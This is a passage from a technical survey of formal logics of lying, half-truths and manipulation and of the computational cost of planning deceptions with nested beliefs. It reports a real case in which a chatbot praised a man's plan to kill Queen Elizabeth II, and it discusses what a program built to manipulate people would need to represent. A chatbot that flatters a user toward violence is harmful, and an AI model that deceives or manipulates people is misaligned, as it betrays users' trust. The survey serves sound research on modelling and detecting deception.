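| Lie | C_ab σ ∧ B_a ¬σ ∧ I_a B_b σ | A job applicant claims a skill in technical writing that she knows she lacks. |
| Bullshit | C_ab σ ∧ ¬B_a σ ∧ ¬B_a ¬σ | A consultant paid by the hour recommends shares without any view on whether they are the best investment. |
| Withholding information | ¬C_ab σ ∧ B_a σ ∧ I_a ¬B_b σ | An applicant does not mention his criminal record, so that the employer won't know of it. |
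| Half-truth | see below | John tells Mary about his permanent job but not that the company is nearly bankrupt. |

The philosopher James Mahon defines a lie as a statement that the speaker believes is false and intends the hearer to believe. The statement does not actually have to be false. Jokes and metaphors are not lies, because the speaker does not intend the hearer to believe them. *On the Logic of Lying*, by van Ditmarsch, van Eijck and colleagues, traces the requirement of an intent to deceive back to Augustine.

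Mahon noticed that this definition misses some lies. Suppose a crime boss learns that one of his men is an undercover FBI agent, and tells him that the organisation has no informants. The boss only wants the agent to think that the boss believes this, since he cannot hope that the agent will believe it. Sakama and colleagues cover this case by defining a lie about truthfulness, which replaces I_a B_b σ with I_a B_b B_a σ.

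A half-truth involves two formulas, the true statement σ and the false conclusion δ that the hearer is supposed to draw from it:

HT_ab(σ, δ) = C_ab σ ∧ B_a σ ∧ I_a B_b σ ∧ ¬B_a B_b δ ∧ B_a B_b(σ → δ) ∧ B_a ¬δ ∧ ¬C_ab ¬δ ∧ I_a B_b δ

John wants to marry Mary. He truthfully tells her that he has a permanent job (σ) and wants her to believe it. He does not think that she already expects him to have a stable income (δ), but he thinks she believes that a permanent job brings one. He believes that his income will not be stable, but he doesn't tell her this, because he wants her to believe that it will be.

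A liar who says σ also withholds ¬σ, and John withholds ¬δ. A lie combined with a truth is still a lie, so the applicant is lying if she claims skill in both typing and technical writing and can only type. Under Sakama and colleagues' formulas, two half-truths with the same false conclusion also always combine into a third. If Mary believes σ → δ, she also believes (σ ∧ λ) → δ, whatever λ is, because → is the material conditional. This contradicts their plausible view that the combination can fail, since a hearer might draw the conclusion from either of two true remarks but not from both together. For example, Mary might stop expecting a stable income if John added a second fact about his employer.

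### Lying for a purpose

Most liars want more than for someone to believe the lie. Sakama and colleagues define lying about σ with the objective φ as follows:

O-LIE_ab(σ, φ) = I_a B_b φ ∧ ¬B_a B_b φ ∧ B_a B_b(σ → φ) ∧ B_a ¬σ ∧ C_ab σ

In their example, a salesperson wants a customer to buy a product, thinks the customer would buy it if it were of high quality, and falsely says that it is. Here σ is "the product is of high quality" and φ is "the customer will buy it". The speaker need not care whether the hearer believes σ itself. For example, a woman who tells a telephone salesperson that she has something on the stove only wants him to believe she can't talk.

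The logic has no operator for the customer's actions, so the objective is that the customer *believes* he will buy. Bonnet and colleagues' logic of influence addresses this by deriving the customer's choice from his belief. The material conditional also causes a problem here. If the customer is certain that the product is poor, B_b(σ → φ) is true for every φ. A salesperson who knows this satisfies the third condition for any objective, even though the lie cannot work.

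### Maxims for dishonest agents

The philosopher Paul Grice proposed maxims for cooperative conversation, such as not saying what you believe to be false. Sakama and colleagues add six maxims for agents who are going to be dishonest anyway. Three concern quantity: lie, bullshit and withhold information no more than your objective requires. The other three rank the methods:

- Never lie if bullshit would achieve your objective.
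- Never lie or bullshit if withholding information would achieve it.
- Never do any of these if a half-truth would achieve it.

The reasons are partly moral and partly selfish. A bigger lie moves the hearer's beliefs further from reality, so it is easier to detect and the liar has to be more careful afterwards. If agents follow the maxims, their behaviour also shows how far to trust them. Someone caught telling a half-truth may still be unwilling to lie, but someone caught lying would presumably be willing to use other forms of dishonesty too.

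The ranking depends on judging agents by what they say. Judging them by their aims instead makes half-truths look worse than silence, because someone who tells a half-truth always wants the hearer to believe something the speaker thinks is false, while someone who withholds information may only want to leave the hearer ignorant.

There is a more serious problem with the formulas. The maxim that prefers bullshit to lies becomes:

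B_a(O-LIE_ab(λ, φ) → B_b φ) ∧ B_a(O-BS_ab(σ, φ) → B_b φ) → ¬O-LIE_ab(λ, φ)

O-BS stands for bullshit with an objective. The formula is meant to say that if a thinks both methods would work, a does not lie. But it is true of every agent, however dishonest:

1. Suppose that a does lie about λ with the objective φ. Agents are aware of their own beliefs, intentions and communication, so a believes that it is lying in this way.
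2. If a also believes O-LIE_ab(λ, φ) → B_b φ, then a believes that b believes φ.
3. But O-LIE_ab(λ, φ) includes ¬B_a B_b φ, so this is impossible.

A liar therefore never meets the first condition, so the maxim never forbids a lie. The same argument applies to all nine formulas for Sakama and colleagues' maxims. The problem arises because the logic cannot represent time. The formula ¬B_a B_b φ should describe the situation before the lie, and B_b φ the situation after it. Sakama and colleagues acknowledge that a temporal or dynamic logic would suit changes of belief better. With van Ditmarsch's lying announcements, a can believe both that b does not yet believe φ and that b will believe it after the lie.

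### When dishonesty succeeds

Deceiving someone, unlike lying to them, requires affecting their beliefs. Sakama and colleagues therefore define deception by lying as LIE_ab(σ) ⇒ B_b σ, where ⇒ means that the left side occurs and causes the right side. They define deception by intentional bullshit, by withholding information and by half-truth in the same way.

The causal arrow rules out cases where a did nothing to cause b's belief. They criticise an earlier definition by O'Neill for counting such cases as deception, since it requires only that a disbelieves σ and wants b to believe it, and that b does believe it. Bonnet and colleagues' Deceives also avoids this problem.

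Sakama and colleagues describe deception as causing a false belief, but their formula doesn't require σ to be false. If a liar wrongly believes that σ is false and the hearer believes the lie, the hearer ends up with a true belief about σ. The only false belief the lie causes is that the speaker was sincere. Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall* (1939) is about a lie like this.

### Judging lies and retractions

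In the story, Falangists in the Spanish Civil War ask the anarchist Pablo where his comrade Ramon is hiding. Pablo believes Ramon is with his family. To mislead the Falangists, he says "at the cemetery", but Ramon has in fact gone there and dies as a result.

A standard language for software agents could not represent Pablo's answer. In FIPA-ACL, whose specification dates from 2002, an agent may send the message *inform* only if it believes the content. Icard, Bourgne and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts*, relax this sincerity condition so that they can evaluate lies as well as honest statements. They classify statements by whether the speaker believes them and whether they are true:

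| | The statement is true | The statement is false |
|---|---|---|
| **The speaker believes it** | objective truth | erroneous truth |
| **The speaker does not believe it** | erroneous lie | objective lie |

Pablo's answer is an erroneous lie. In their version of the story he has already told an objective lie, that Ramon is in Madrid. A logic program derives the consequences of each answer twice, once from Pablo's beliefs and once from the facts, and then applies five moral tests:

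| Test | "Madrid" | "The cemetery" |
|---|---|---|
| Never lie and never enable a killing (after Kant) | forbidden | forbidden |
| Lie only to those who don't deserve the truth (after Constant) | permitted | permitted |
| Lie only if honesty would be worse | permitted | permitted |
| Choose the best expected consequences | permitted if Pablo then escapes | forbidden |
| Choose the best actual consequences | permitted | forbidden |

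A killing has a value of −4, and other harm to a person has a value of −3. Pablo expects that if the Falangists search distant Madrid, he will have time to escape and nobody will be harmed. If they search the cemetery, he expects them to find nothing and punish him, which has a value of −3. In fact, the cemetery search leads to Ramon's death. Naming the family's house would be honest, but Pablo would expect it to lead to a killing. Under the program's rules, silence violates neither Kantian duty.

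The two tests that allow exceptions to honesty give the same result for Pablo, but not if the questioner is a friend who isn't murderous by nature and has a private motive to kill Ramon. The friend has not forfeited the right to the truth, so only the test that compares consequences permits the lie.

The program needs no nested beliefs because the modeller supplies a plain fact, called *credible*, for whether the Falangists would believe an answer. The program also treats a speaker who does not believe a statement as believing it is false, so it classifies bullshit as lying. It does not represent an intention to deceive, so it would also classify an obvious joke as a lie.

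Honest speakers also have obligations once they learn they were wrong. *Honest but Wrong* (Icard, Bourgne and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a legal assistant who tells a client that the deadline for an appeal is 30 days, then learns that the rule has changed and the deadline is 15 days. FIPA-ACL has a message for corrections, *disconfirm*, which a sender may use if it believes φ is false and thinks the receiver believes φ or is unsure about it.

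A duty not to lie never requires the assistant to send this message. The original advice was honest when given, so later discoveries cannot make it a lie, and saying nothing is not a dishonest statement. Icard and colleagues therefore add a duty of persistent honesty, which forbids leaving an assertion uncorrected when the speaker no longer believes it but thinks the hearer finds it credible. A test of consequences also requires the correction, because the client would otherwise miss the deadline. If the 15 days have already passed, persistent honesty still forbids silence, but the test of consequences permits it because the correction no longer prevents any harm.

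This duty also covers people who do not count as withholding information. Withholding, as defined, requires an intention to keep the hearer ignorant, and an assistant who can't be bothered to call the client has no such intention. Here too, *credible* stands in for a belief about the client's beliefs. If the client had read the new rule in the meantime, the modeller would have to change the *credible* fact by hand.

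### Deliberate effects and manipulation

A manipulator wants someone to act, and wants to hide having arranged it. Leturc and Bonnet (2020), in *A Deliberate BIAT Logic for Modeling Manipulations*, take this description from social scientists, who generally distinguish manipulation from open persuasion and from coercion. BIAT stands for "brings it about that". Besides K and B, the logic has two operators for what agents bring about:

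- E_i φ means that i's actions lead to φ, including as a side effect.
- E_i^d φ means that φ is a deliberate effect of i, one that i has decided on and anticipated.

In an example from Leturc and Bonnet, a driver crashes a car on purpose to claim the insurance, and someone dies. The driver caused the death, but not deliberately. The *dstit* operator in Bonnet and colleagues' logic cannot distinguish the death from the deliberate crash, since neither was inevitable.

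E_i works like the operators for knowledge, with arrows that satisfy S5. For E_i^d, each world has a list of sets of worlds that represent i's deliberate effects there. E_i^d φ is true at a world if the set of all worlds where φ is true is on that list. The main axioms are:

- E_i^d φ → E_i φ: deliberate effects are effects.
- E_i^d φ ∧ E_i^d ψ → E_i^d(φ ∧ ψ): an agent who deliberately brings about two things deliberately brings about both together.
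- ¬E_i^d ⊤: nobody deliberately brings about a logical truth (⊤).
- E_i^d φ → K_i E_i^d φ and ¬E_i^d φ → K_i ¬E_i^d φ: agents know what they do and do not bring about deliberately.

The converse of the second axiom does not hold. Someone who deliberately eats a hazelnut cake is not performing two separate deliberate acts, eating the hazelnuts and eating the dough. By contrast, Sakama and colleagues model an agent as intending every logical consequence of what it intends.

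Manipulation then has the following basic form:

E_i^d(E_j φ ∧ ¬K_j E_i^d E_j φ ∧ ψ), for some ψ

In words, i deliberately ensures that j's actions lead to φ and that j does not know i is deliberately arranging this. The formula ψ covers any other aims i may have at the same time. Because ψ comes from a finite set of formulas that the agents can reason about, failing to find manipulation rules it out only if no agent is considering anything outside this set.

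There are four versions of what the manipulator wants from the victim:

| | Soft | Strong |
|---|---|---|
| **Constructive**: get j to do something | E_i^d E_j φ | E_i^d E_j^d φ |
| **Destructive**: keep j from doing something | E_i^d ¬E_j φ | E_i^d ¬E_j^d φ |

Each version can involve either epistemic concealment, where j does not *know* of the plan, or doxastic concealment, where j does not *believe* it exists, which makes eight forms. An advertiser who uses hidden subliminal images practises soft constructive manipulation. Someone who secretly steers how others vote practises strong constructive manipulation, because the voters choose the option deliberately. An "eclipse attack", in which a hacker cuts a computer off from its network without the computer detecting it, is soft destructive manipulation. The label "strong" is misleading for destructive manipulation, since keeping j from doing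 something deliberately is easier than keeping j from doing it at all.

Leturc and Bonnet also prove that E_i^d E_j φ implies E_i φ, so whatever the manipulator gets the victim to bring about is also an effect of the manipulator's own actions. They conclude that a manipulator shares responsibility for illegal acts the victim commits.

### The seller and the customer

Leturc and Bonnet test the definition on an online sale. The seller, i, tells the customer, j, that she can trust him on quality and is free to check for herself. Telling people that they are free to choose is a known technique for getting them to comply. Let p mean that the customer trusts the seller and q that she buys. The model has four worlds:

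| World | What happens | p | q | Worlds the customer considers possible | E_i^d E_j q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w | The seller builds trust to make her buy | true | true | w, v | true |
| v | The seller builds trust, but not to make her buy, and she buys | true | true | w, v | false |
| u | She buys without trusting him, and knows what he is after | false | true | u | true |
| a | She neither trusts him nor buys | false | false | a | false |

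The seller always knows which world is actual. To check for manipulation at w, we work from the inside of the formula outwards:

1. E_j q is true at w, v and u, because the customer's actions lead to a purchase at all three. The set {w, v, u} is on the seller's list at w and at u, so E_i^d E_j q is true at those two worlds.
2. At w the customer considers v possible, where E_i^d E_j q is false. She therefore does not know at w that he is deliberately making her buy. She knows it only at u.
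3. ¬K_j E_i^d E_j q is thus true at w, v and a. The set {w, v, a} is on the seller's list at w, so he deliberately keeps her from knowing.
4. By the axiom for conjunctions, he deliberately brings about both her purchase and her ignorance. This is soft constructive manipulation with epistemic concealment.

The model also shows a flaw in the definition. "She buys and does not know of his plan" is true at w and v, the same worlds where she trusts him. At v the seller deliberately builds trust, so {w, v} is on his list there. The semantics treats formulas that are true at the same worlds as equivalent, so the formula for manipulation is also true at v. But at v the seller is not deliberately making her buy, so he has no plan to hide. Adding E_i^d E_j φ as a separate condition repairs the definition, leaving w as the only world where this kind of manipulation takes place.

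### What the manipulator has to know

The definition of manipulation does not mention the manipulator's knowledge, but it implies that he knows something about the victim's. Write θ for everything he deliberately brings about, E_j φ ∧ ¬K_j E_i^d E_j φ ∧ ψ:

1. By definition, E_i^d θ.
2. Agents know their deliberate effects, so K_i E_i^d θ.
3. E_i^d θ implies E_i θ, and E_i θ implies θ by axiom T. Since i knows these logical truths, K_i θ follows.
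4. Knowing a conjunction means knowing its parts, so K_i ¬K_j E_i^d E_j φ.

The manipulator therefore knows that the victim does not know that he is deliberately making her act. A program that manipulates people in this sense by design has to represent what they know about its plans.

### A victim who suspects

In the original model, the customer at w has no settled view about whether the seller is manipulating her. Suppose instead that she correctly suspects him. We can represent this by changing only her belief arrows, so that those from w and v all lead to w. She now believes at w that the seller is deliberately making her buy, but she still does not know it, because she cannot rule out v.

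The seller is still manipulating her under epistemic concealment, but not under doxastic concealment. At every world where she buys, she believes he has the plan, so he cannot bring about a purchase without that belief. Leturc and Bonnet's general definition is met by either form of concealment, so she is manipulated under that definition.

This seems right in some cases. A customer who assumes that every seller is trying to manipulate her can still fall for a well-hidden trick, but a definition that required doxastic concealment would not count her as manipulated. However, the social scientists whom Leturc and Bonnet cite say that the victim of manipulation cannot identify it, and a customer who has correctly worked out the seller's plan comes close to identifying it. Neither belief nor knowledge quite matches this idea. A better condition might be that the victim has no good evidence of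 the plan, but the logic cannot express that.

Suspicion does not always protect people from deception. Icard's *The Surprise Deception Paradox* analyses a puzzle from the logician Raymond Smullyan, whose brother announced on the morning of 1 April 1925 that he would deceive him that day. Smullyan waited all day for a trick that never came, so his brother had deceived him by doing nothing.

Leturc and Bonnet drop axiom 5 for knowledge. In their longer article, *Reasoning about manipulation in multi-agent systems* (2022), they explain that they want to model people too, and people do not always know that they do not know something. Dropping the axiom suits the study of manipulation, because with it every victim would know that she does not know whether someone is manipulating her. In the four-world model, however, the customer's arrows happen to satisfy axiom 5, so she does know that she does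 not know.

### Coercion, persuasion and credible lies

Leturc and Bonnet define several related terms with the same operators. The optional ψ is left out here:

| Term | Formula |
|---|---|
| Coercion | E_i^d(E_j^d φ ∧ K_j E_i^d E_j^d φ) |
| Persuasion | E_i^d B_j φ |
| Source concealment | E_i^d(B_j φ ∧ ¬K_j E_i^d B_j φ) |
| Credible lie | B_i ¬φ ∧ E_i^d(B_j φ ∧ ¬K_j B_i ¬φ) |

Coercion requires the victim to know that he is being influenced, whereas manipulation requires him not to know. A robber with a gun, for example, makes sure that the victim knows why he is handing over his wallet. But the formula for coercion has no condition about threats or pressure. At u, the customer buys the product knowing that the seller has deliberately arranged the purchase, and Leturc and Bonnet count this as coercion. By the same standard, a friend who gets me to help by openly asking is coercing me.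 To exclude such cases, the definition would need a condition about what the person would lose by refusing.

Source concealment fits people who spread rumours on the stock market and hide that they are doing so to influence prices. In a credible lie, the liar hides his disbelief, and the hearer must believe φ. The crime boss does not tell a credible lie, since the FBI agent knows that there is an informant. A credible lie does not need words. Someone who leaves a light on so that burglars think he is at home satisfies the formula if they believe this and don't know that he believes otherwise.

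A more recent definition of manipulation, from Brännström, Sakama and Nieves (2025) in *Formal Verification of Manipulation Dialogues*, focuses on beliefs that change gradually. It requires belief change, concealment and intent, but not false statements. They represent a conversation as a network of arguments that support or attack one another, and compute how strongly each participant believes each argument.

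The framework's example comes from a real case in which a chatbot encouraged a man who wanted to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He said he thought this was his purpose, and the chatbot called that very wise. When he asked why, it replied that he was very well trained. In the model, his belief in his purpose starts at 0.2, below the 0.3 threshold for belief. It rises to 0.8 after the chatbot's praise, falls to 0.4 when he asks why, and returns to 0.8 after the reply. The framework classifies the exchange as successful manipulation.

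The result depends on beliefs that the modellers supplied. They assume that the man did not believe his opening statement, so the framework even classifies it as a lie. The framework also represents a's intention that b will believe p as B_a B_b p, with a later time for b's belief. This formula expresses only a prediction, and a teacher can expect a pupil to misunderstand a lesson without intending it. The framework's concept of concealment also differs from Leturc and Bonnet's. It requires that the hearer not see how an argument bears on a conclusion, but the hearer may still see the manipulator's plan.

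### What each definition requires

The table below compares the definitions, including van Ditmarsch's lying announcements and Bonnet and colleagues' Deceives. The last column gives the order of theory of mind that the speaker or manipulator needs, assuming that φ and σ are plain facts. An intention such as I_a B_b σ counts as first-order because agent a has to represent one of agent b's beliefs.

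| Term | Must the content be false? | Must the agent believe it false? | Is intention required? | Must it succeed? | Must the agent hide a belief or plan? | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective lie | yes | yes | no | no | no | 0 |
| Lying announcement | no | yes | no | no | no | 0 |
| Bullshit | no | no | no | no | no | 0 |
| Lie, with or without an objective | no | yes | yes | no | no | 1 |
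| Lie about truthfulness | no | yes | yes | no | no | 2 |
| Withholding information | no | no | yes | no | no | 1 |
| Half-truth | no | only the conclusion | yes | no | no | 1 |
| Deception by lying | no | yes | yes | yes | no | 1 |
| Deceives(i, j, φ) | no | yes | must be knowing | yes | no | 1 |
| Persuasion | no | no | yes | yes | no | 1 |
| Credible lie | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | 2 |
| Source concealment | no | no | yes | yes | yes | 3 |
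| Soft manipulation | no | no | yes | yes | yes | 2 |
| Strong manipulation | no | no | yes | yes | yes | 3 |
| Coercion | no | no | yes | yes | no, the plan must be known | 3 |

Only the objective lie has to be false, so a fact-checker who looked for false statements would miss most of what these definitions cover.

The last four orders depend on treating deliberateness as a mental state. In strong manipulation, i knows that j does not know that i deliberately gets j to do something deliberately, which attributes mental states to j, then to i, then to j again. Soft manipulation omits the last attribution. If deliberate effects were physical facts, manipulation and coercion would be first-order, and source concealment would be second-order because i would still have to represent what j knows about the cause of j's belief. Treating deliberateness as a mental state fits Leturc and Bonnet's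 account better, since a deliberate effect is one that an agent has decided on and anticipated.

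## The computational cost of nested beliefs

A program that manipulates people in Leturc and Bonnet's strong sense needs third-order theory of mind, and even an ordinary lie takes first-order reasoning. How much computation this requires depends on the problem the program has to solve:

- Model checking: is a given formula true at a given world of a Kripke model?
- Satisfiability: is there any model in which a given formula is true?
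- Plan existence: given a starting model, a set of possible actions and a goal, does any sequence of actions achieve the goal?

### Checking formulas and testing consistency

Model checking takes little computation. To evaluate B_a B_b p, a program marks the worlds where p is true, then marks the worlds from which b's arrows lead only to those worlds. It repeats the second step with a's arrows, starting from the new marks. Each operator takes one pass through the arrows, so ten nested operators take ten passes. Building the model can take much more computation, because the model can become enormous.

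Satisfiability is harder than model checking. It matters for an agent that stores formulas instead of a model, because its beliefs imply a conclusion exactly when they cannot all be true together with the conclusion's negation. With two or more agents, the problem is PSPACE-complete for S5, so a polynomial amount of memory is enough, but nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm. The usual method tries to build a model, adding a new world whenever a formula requires one. The formula's modal depth limits how long a chain of these worlds can get. The method only has to store one chain at a time, but it may have to try exponentially many.

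Deciding whether a formula is satisfiable can take more computation in richer languages. With common knowledge, the problem is EXPTIME-complete (Engesser, Herzig and Perrotin 2024, *Towards Epistemic-Doxastic Planning with Observation and Revision*), so it provably takes exponential time in the worst case. For the full language of DEL, with event models, it is NEXPTIME-complete, which is at least as hard. Adding only public announcements leaves it in PSPACE (Lorini and Romero 2019, *Decision Procedures for Epistemic Logic Exploiting Belief Bases*).

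### Planning to create a false belief

A deceiver might ask whether any sequence of actions would give Bob a false belief about p while keeping Carol's beliefs correct. Bolander and Andersen proved in 2011 that this problem, called plan existence, is undecidable for DEL in general, so no algorithm answers every such question correctly. A program can try all single actions, then all sequences of two, and so on. This search will find a deception that works if one exists, but it may never end if none does.

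Later work located the boundary more precisely. The table combines results from *A Gentle Introduction to Epistemic Planning* (2017) and *An Undecidability Proof for the Plan Existence Problem* (Achilleos, 2026). "Plain" means without belief or knowledge operators.

| Preconditions | Postconditions | Is plan existence decidable? |
|---|---|---|
| plain, and only certain actions such as public and private announcements | none | yes, NP-complete |
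| plain | none | yes, PSPACE-complete |
| plain | plain | yes, but the known bound is very high |
| modal depth at most 1 | none | no |
| modal depth at most 1 | plain | no |
| modal depth at most 2 | none | no |

For a goal that nests beliefs n levels deep (modal depth n), the bound on the running time is a tower of n + 1 exponentials, so each further level adds another exponential.

The case of depth 1 without postconditions was open until Achilleos proved it undecidable. This case is relevant to lying because van Ditmarsch's lying announcement of a plain fact φ has the precondition B_a ¬φ, which has depth 1. Planning is decidable if all preconditions are plain facts, but such preconditions cannot distinguish a lie from an honest mistake. Achilleos's proof uses specially constructed events, so it leaves open whether planning with lying announcements alone is undecidable.

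The proof starts from a puzzle about tiles, Post's Correspondence Problem, which logicians already knew to be undecidable. Each tile has one string of 0s and 1s at the top and another at the bottom. The problem is to decide whether some row of tiles, with repetitions allowed, has the same string along the top and bottom. For example, a tile with 0 above 01 followed by a tile with 10 above 0 gives 010 on both lines.

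Achilleos turns any set of tiles into a planning problem. Two chains of worlds spell out the top and bottom strings. In the first stage of a plan, each action adds a tile to the row by lengthening both chains. In the second stage, each action removes the last symbol from both chains if the two symbols match. The goal is to remove every symbol, so a plan exists exactly when the tile puzzle has a solution. An algorithm that decides whether a plan exists would therefore decide whether the tile puzzle has a solution, and no algorithm can do that.

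With two or more agents, the result holds whichever of the usual axioms their beliefs satisfy. With one agent, the problem is decidable if the agent's beliefs satisfy axiom 5, because deeply nested beliefs can then be reduced to shallower ones.

### How repeated updates enlarge a model

Planning is so hard partly because models can grow without limit. Burigana, Felli and colleagues (2023), in *A Semantic Approach to Decidability in Epistemic Planning (Extended Version)*, illustrate this with two generals who can communicate only through a messenger, whom the enemy may capture. At first, general a has decided to attack at dawn and general b does not know this, so the model needs two worlds. It needs three after a's message arrives, four after b's confirmation arrives, and one more for every further message that gets through. The number of worlds can keep growing even though the model has only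 three atomic propositions, because the worlds also differ in what the generals know about each other.

Models can grow much faster than this. Suppose that p is true, ten people are unsure whether it is, and someone tells them one at a time in private. Each event model has the same two events as Carol's whisper to Ann, so product update pairs every p-world with both events and the one world where p is false only with *nothing*. The number of p-worlds therefore doubles each time, which gives 2ᵏ + 1 worlds after k messages. Not all of them are necessarily needed:

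| Messages | Worlds after product update | Worlds needed if nobody suspects other messages | Worlds needed if everyone thinks others may have been told |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| 10 | 1,025 | 13 | 1,025 |

If nobody suspects anything, each person who has been told believes that they are the only one. A program needs only the actual world, ten worlds in which one person has been told, and two in which nobody has. It can delete the rest because no chain of arrows leads to them from the actual world. If people wonder who else has been told, chains of arrows lead to every combination of people who might have been told, and the program has to keep all 1,025 worlds.

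Lorini and Romero criticise DEL because private announcements make its models grow exponentially. The models do grow this way when people are suspicious, but not when they are unsuspecting, provided the program deletes worlds it does not need. Modelling an unsuspecting victim therefore takes much less computation than modelling a wary one. Some versions of DEL planning are only PSPACE-complete, but Engesser and colleagues point out that these versions typically exclude actions that make agents less certain, and so cannot represent most false-belief tasks.

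Burigana and colleagues limit the size of models by adding an axiom to S5:

K_i K_j φ → K_j K_i φ

Under this axiom, if i knows that j knows φ, then j knows that i knows φ. They prove that this makes planning decidable, and they recommend it for cooperative teams whose members act and communicate in the open. It would be a poor choice for modelling deception. When Ann e-mailed Bob about dinner, Bob knew that Ann knew about it, but Ann did not know that Bob knew. The axiom excludes this situation, so Bob could not credibly claim that he never read the e-mail. Weakening the axiom can make planning undecidable again. One weaker version requires agents to swap places only in longer alternating chains, such as K_i K_j K_i K_j φ, and makes planning decidable for two agents but not for three or more.

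### Hearers who draw every conclusion

Standard epistemic logic assumes that people draw every logical consequence of what they know. This assumption, called logical omniscience, distorts predictions about deception in both directions.

An omniscient hearer notices at once if any consequence of a lie contradicts something they believe, however long the derivation. Real people often miss such contradictions, so the logic underestimates how often lies succeed. But some deceptions work only if the hearer draws a particular conclusion. John's half-truth about his permanent job fails if Mary never thinks about his income and so doesn't conclude that it will be stable, yet the logic predicts that the deception will succeed.

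A robot that uses this logic to predict people has the same problem. Lorini and Romero observe that the robot can represent what a person could work out given enough time, but not what the person actually believes.

### Agents with limited depth

*Depth-bounded Epistemic Logic* (Arthaud and Rinard, 2023) removes part of this idealisation by giving each agent a depth at each world. K_a φ is true only if φ is true at every world agent a considers possible and a's depth is at least the modal depth of φ. An agent of depth 0 can know plain facts but nothing about what anyone knows. At depth 1 it can also know what others know about those facts, which is first-order theory of mind. The language includes formulas about depth, such as P_b^2 for "b has depth at least 2", so agents can reason about each other's limits. Agents may also be unsure of their own depth.

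An agent uses up depth when it processes an announcement. Under the reduction axiom for truthful announcements, whether agent a will know ψ after hearing φ depends on whether a already knows [!φ]ψ. The depth of [!φ]ψ is the depth of φ plus the depth of ψ, so an agent of depth 2 that processes an announcement of depth 1 has depth 1 left.

If an announcement is nested too deeply for some agents to understand, the update keeps two versions of each world where the announcement is true, one in which someone made it and one in which nobody did. Those agents cannot tell the two versions apart. They still know the same plain facts as before, but they may no longer be sure what others do not know, because others may have understood the announcement.

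Arthaud and Rinard rejected two simpler designs. In the first, every announcement reduces every agent's depth, whether or not the agent can follow it. This leads to what they call amnesia, where an agent whose depth falls below zero knows nothing, not even logical truths. In the second, only agents who can follow an announcement process it, but the update does not keep a version of the model in which the announcement was not made. This allows knowledge leakage, where a shallow agent learns what a deeper agent concluded from an announcement that the shallow agent did not understand.

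Arthaud and Rinard illustrate leakage with three muddy children, of depth 2, 1 and 0. The children are told that the second child knows that the third does not know she is muddy. This announcement has depth 2, so only the first child can follow it, and she works out that she is muddy herself. In the flawed design, the second child then knows that the first has worked this out, even though she could not follow the announcement. The logic that Arthaud and Rinard prefer avoids both problems, but each announcement can double the number of worlds, and model checking becomes NP-hard.

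They also calculate how much depth the muddy children puzzle requires. If k children are muddy, a child can work out that she is one of them only if her depth is at least k − 1 and she knows this, because she has to follow k − 1 announcements, each of depth 1, that another child does not know whether he is muddy. These conditions are sufficient if she also knows that another muddy child has depth at least k − 2, that this child knows a third has depth at least k − 3, and so on.

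With three muddy children, each needs second-order reasoning (depth 2). If Premack and Woodruff's limit of about four embedded steps is right, the standard solution fails for groups with more than five muddy children.

A deceiver could exploit such limits. If Ann knows that Bob's depth is only 1, she can expect him to miss a lie that takes second-order reasoning to expose. The announcements in this logic are truthful, though, so modelling her lie would require combining the logic with something like van Ditmarsch's lying announcements. The logic also limits only nesting. A hearer of depth 0 still knows every plain consequence of the plain facts they know, and would notice a contradiction even if it took a thousand steps to derive.

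### Cheaper representations and what they give up

A program that needs only a little nesting can treat "Bob knows that Ann knows p" as a single symbol. An ordinary planning program, which has no belief operators, can then handle it like any other fact. *Efficient multi-agent epistemic planning* (Muise and colleagues, 2022) takes this approach. According to Engesser and colleagues, each symbol in such methods stands for a chain of operators followed by a plain fact or its negation. The planning program treats the symbols as unrelated, so extra rules have to exclude impossible combinations, such as K_b p together with K_b ¬p.

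This approach does not allow "and" or "or" inside the operators. Leaving out "and" does no harm, because knowing p ∧ q is the same as knowing p and knowing q. However, some beliefs cannot be expressed without "or". For example, Bob believed Ann's lie about the shop because he assumed she knew whether it was open. That assumption is B_b(K_a p ∨ K_a ¬p), which no single chain of operators can express.

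Engesser and colleagues' own formalism can express such assumptions. It uses two operators, "i has a true belief about p" and "i has a mere belief about p", where a mere belief is one that is not knowledge. Together they distinguish four attitudes:

| | Mere belief | No mere belief |
|---|---|---|
| **True belief** | lucky belief | observation |
| **No true belief** | false belief | no belief |

In the Sally-Anne task, Sally's observation becomes a lucky belief when she leaves the room and a false belief when Anne moves the marble. With one fact, two agents and at most two nested operators, there are only 13 symbols, and a state is a list of those that are true. A state can never contain more than 13 symbols, however many actions follow, so a search always ends.

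Deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete in this formalism, as it is in classical planning, even though the formalism can represent second-order false-belief tasks like the chocolate task.

The formalism needs less computation because it is strictly limited. It allows at most two nested operators, and it cannot represent a case where Anne notices that Sally isn't looking at the marble but doesn't know what Sally believes about it. The worst limit for modelling deception is that all beliefs come from observation, so a program could plan to move the marble while Sally is out but could not plan to lie to her.

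Lorini and Romero allow unlimited nesting but store each agent's explicit beliefs as a list of formulas, called a belief base. An agent implicitly believes whatever follows from its belief base and the information all agents share. In their example, a human watches a robot move a black ball into box 2. The robot then explicitly believes that the human explicitly believes the ball is in box 2. The robot also has a rule that anyone who explicitly believes the ball is in box 2 also explicitly believes it is not in box 1. The robot therefore implicitly believes that the human explicitly believes the ball is not in box 1.

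The distinction between implicit and explicit belief can also describe a hearer who has all the evidence needed to expose a lie but has not drawn the conclusion. The hearer believes implicitly, but not explicitly, that the statement is false. An action only adds formulas to the belief bases of those who perceive it, so there is no model to copy, and satisfiability remains PSPACE-complete.

However, actions never remove formulas. If the human watches the robot put the ball into box 2 and then take it out, her belief base contains both "the ball is in box 2" and "the ball is not in box 2". According to Engesser and colleagues, the approach also cannot represent false beliefs about who is observing whom, so it handles only first-order false-belief tasks.

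*The Observer–Situation Lattice* (Alqithami, 2026) replaces nested formulas with records that each contain a plain statement, an observer, a situation and a weight. Better-informed observers inherit the records of less-informed ones. Adding a record takes little computation because it affects only the observers who inherit it. But if Anne ranks above Sally, she inherits Sally's false belief about the marble, and a separate procedure has to isolate the contradiction. A modeller can avoid this by ranking neither above the other. Since the records contain only plain statements, the modeller would also have to add another observer to represent Sally as Anne imagines her.

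### Guiding the search with a neural network

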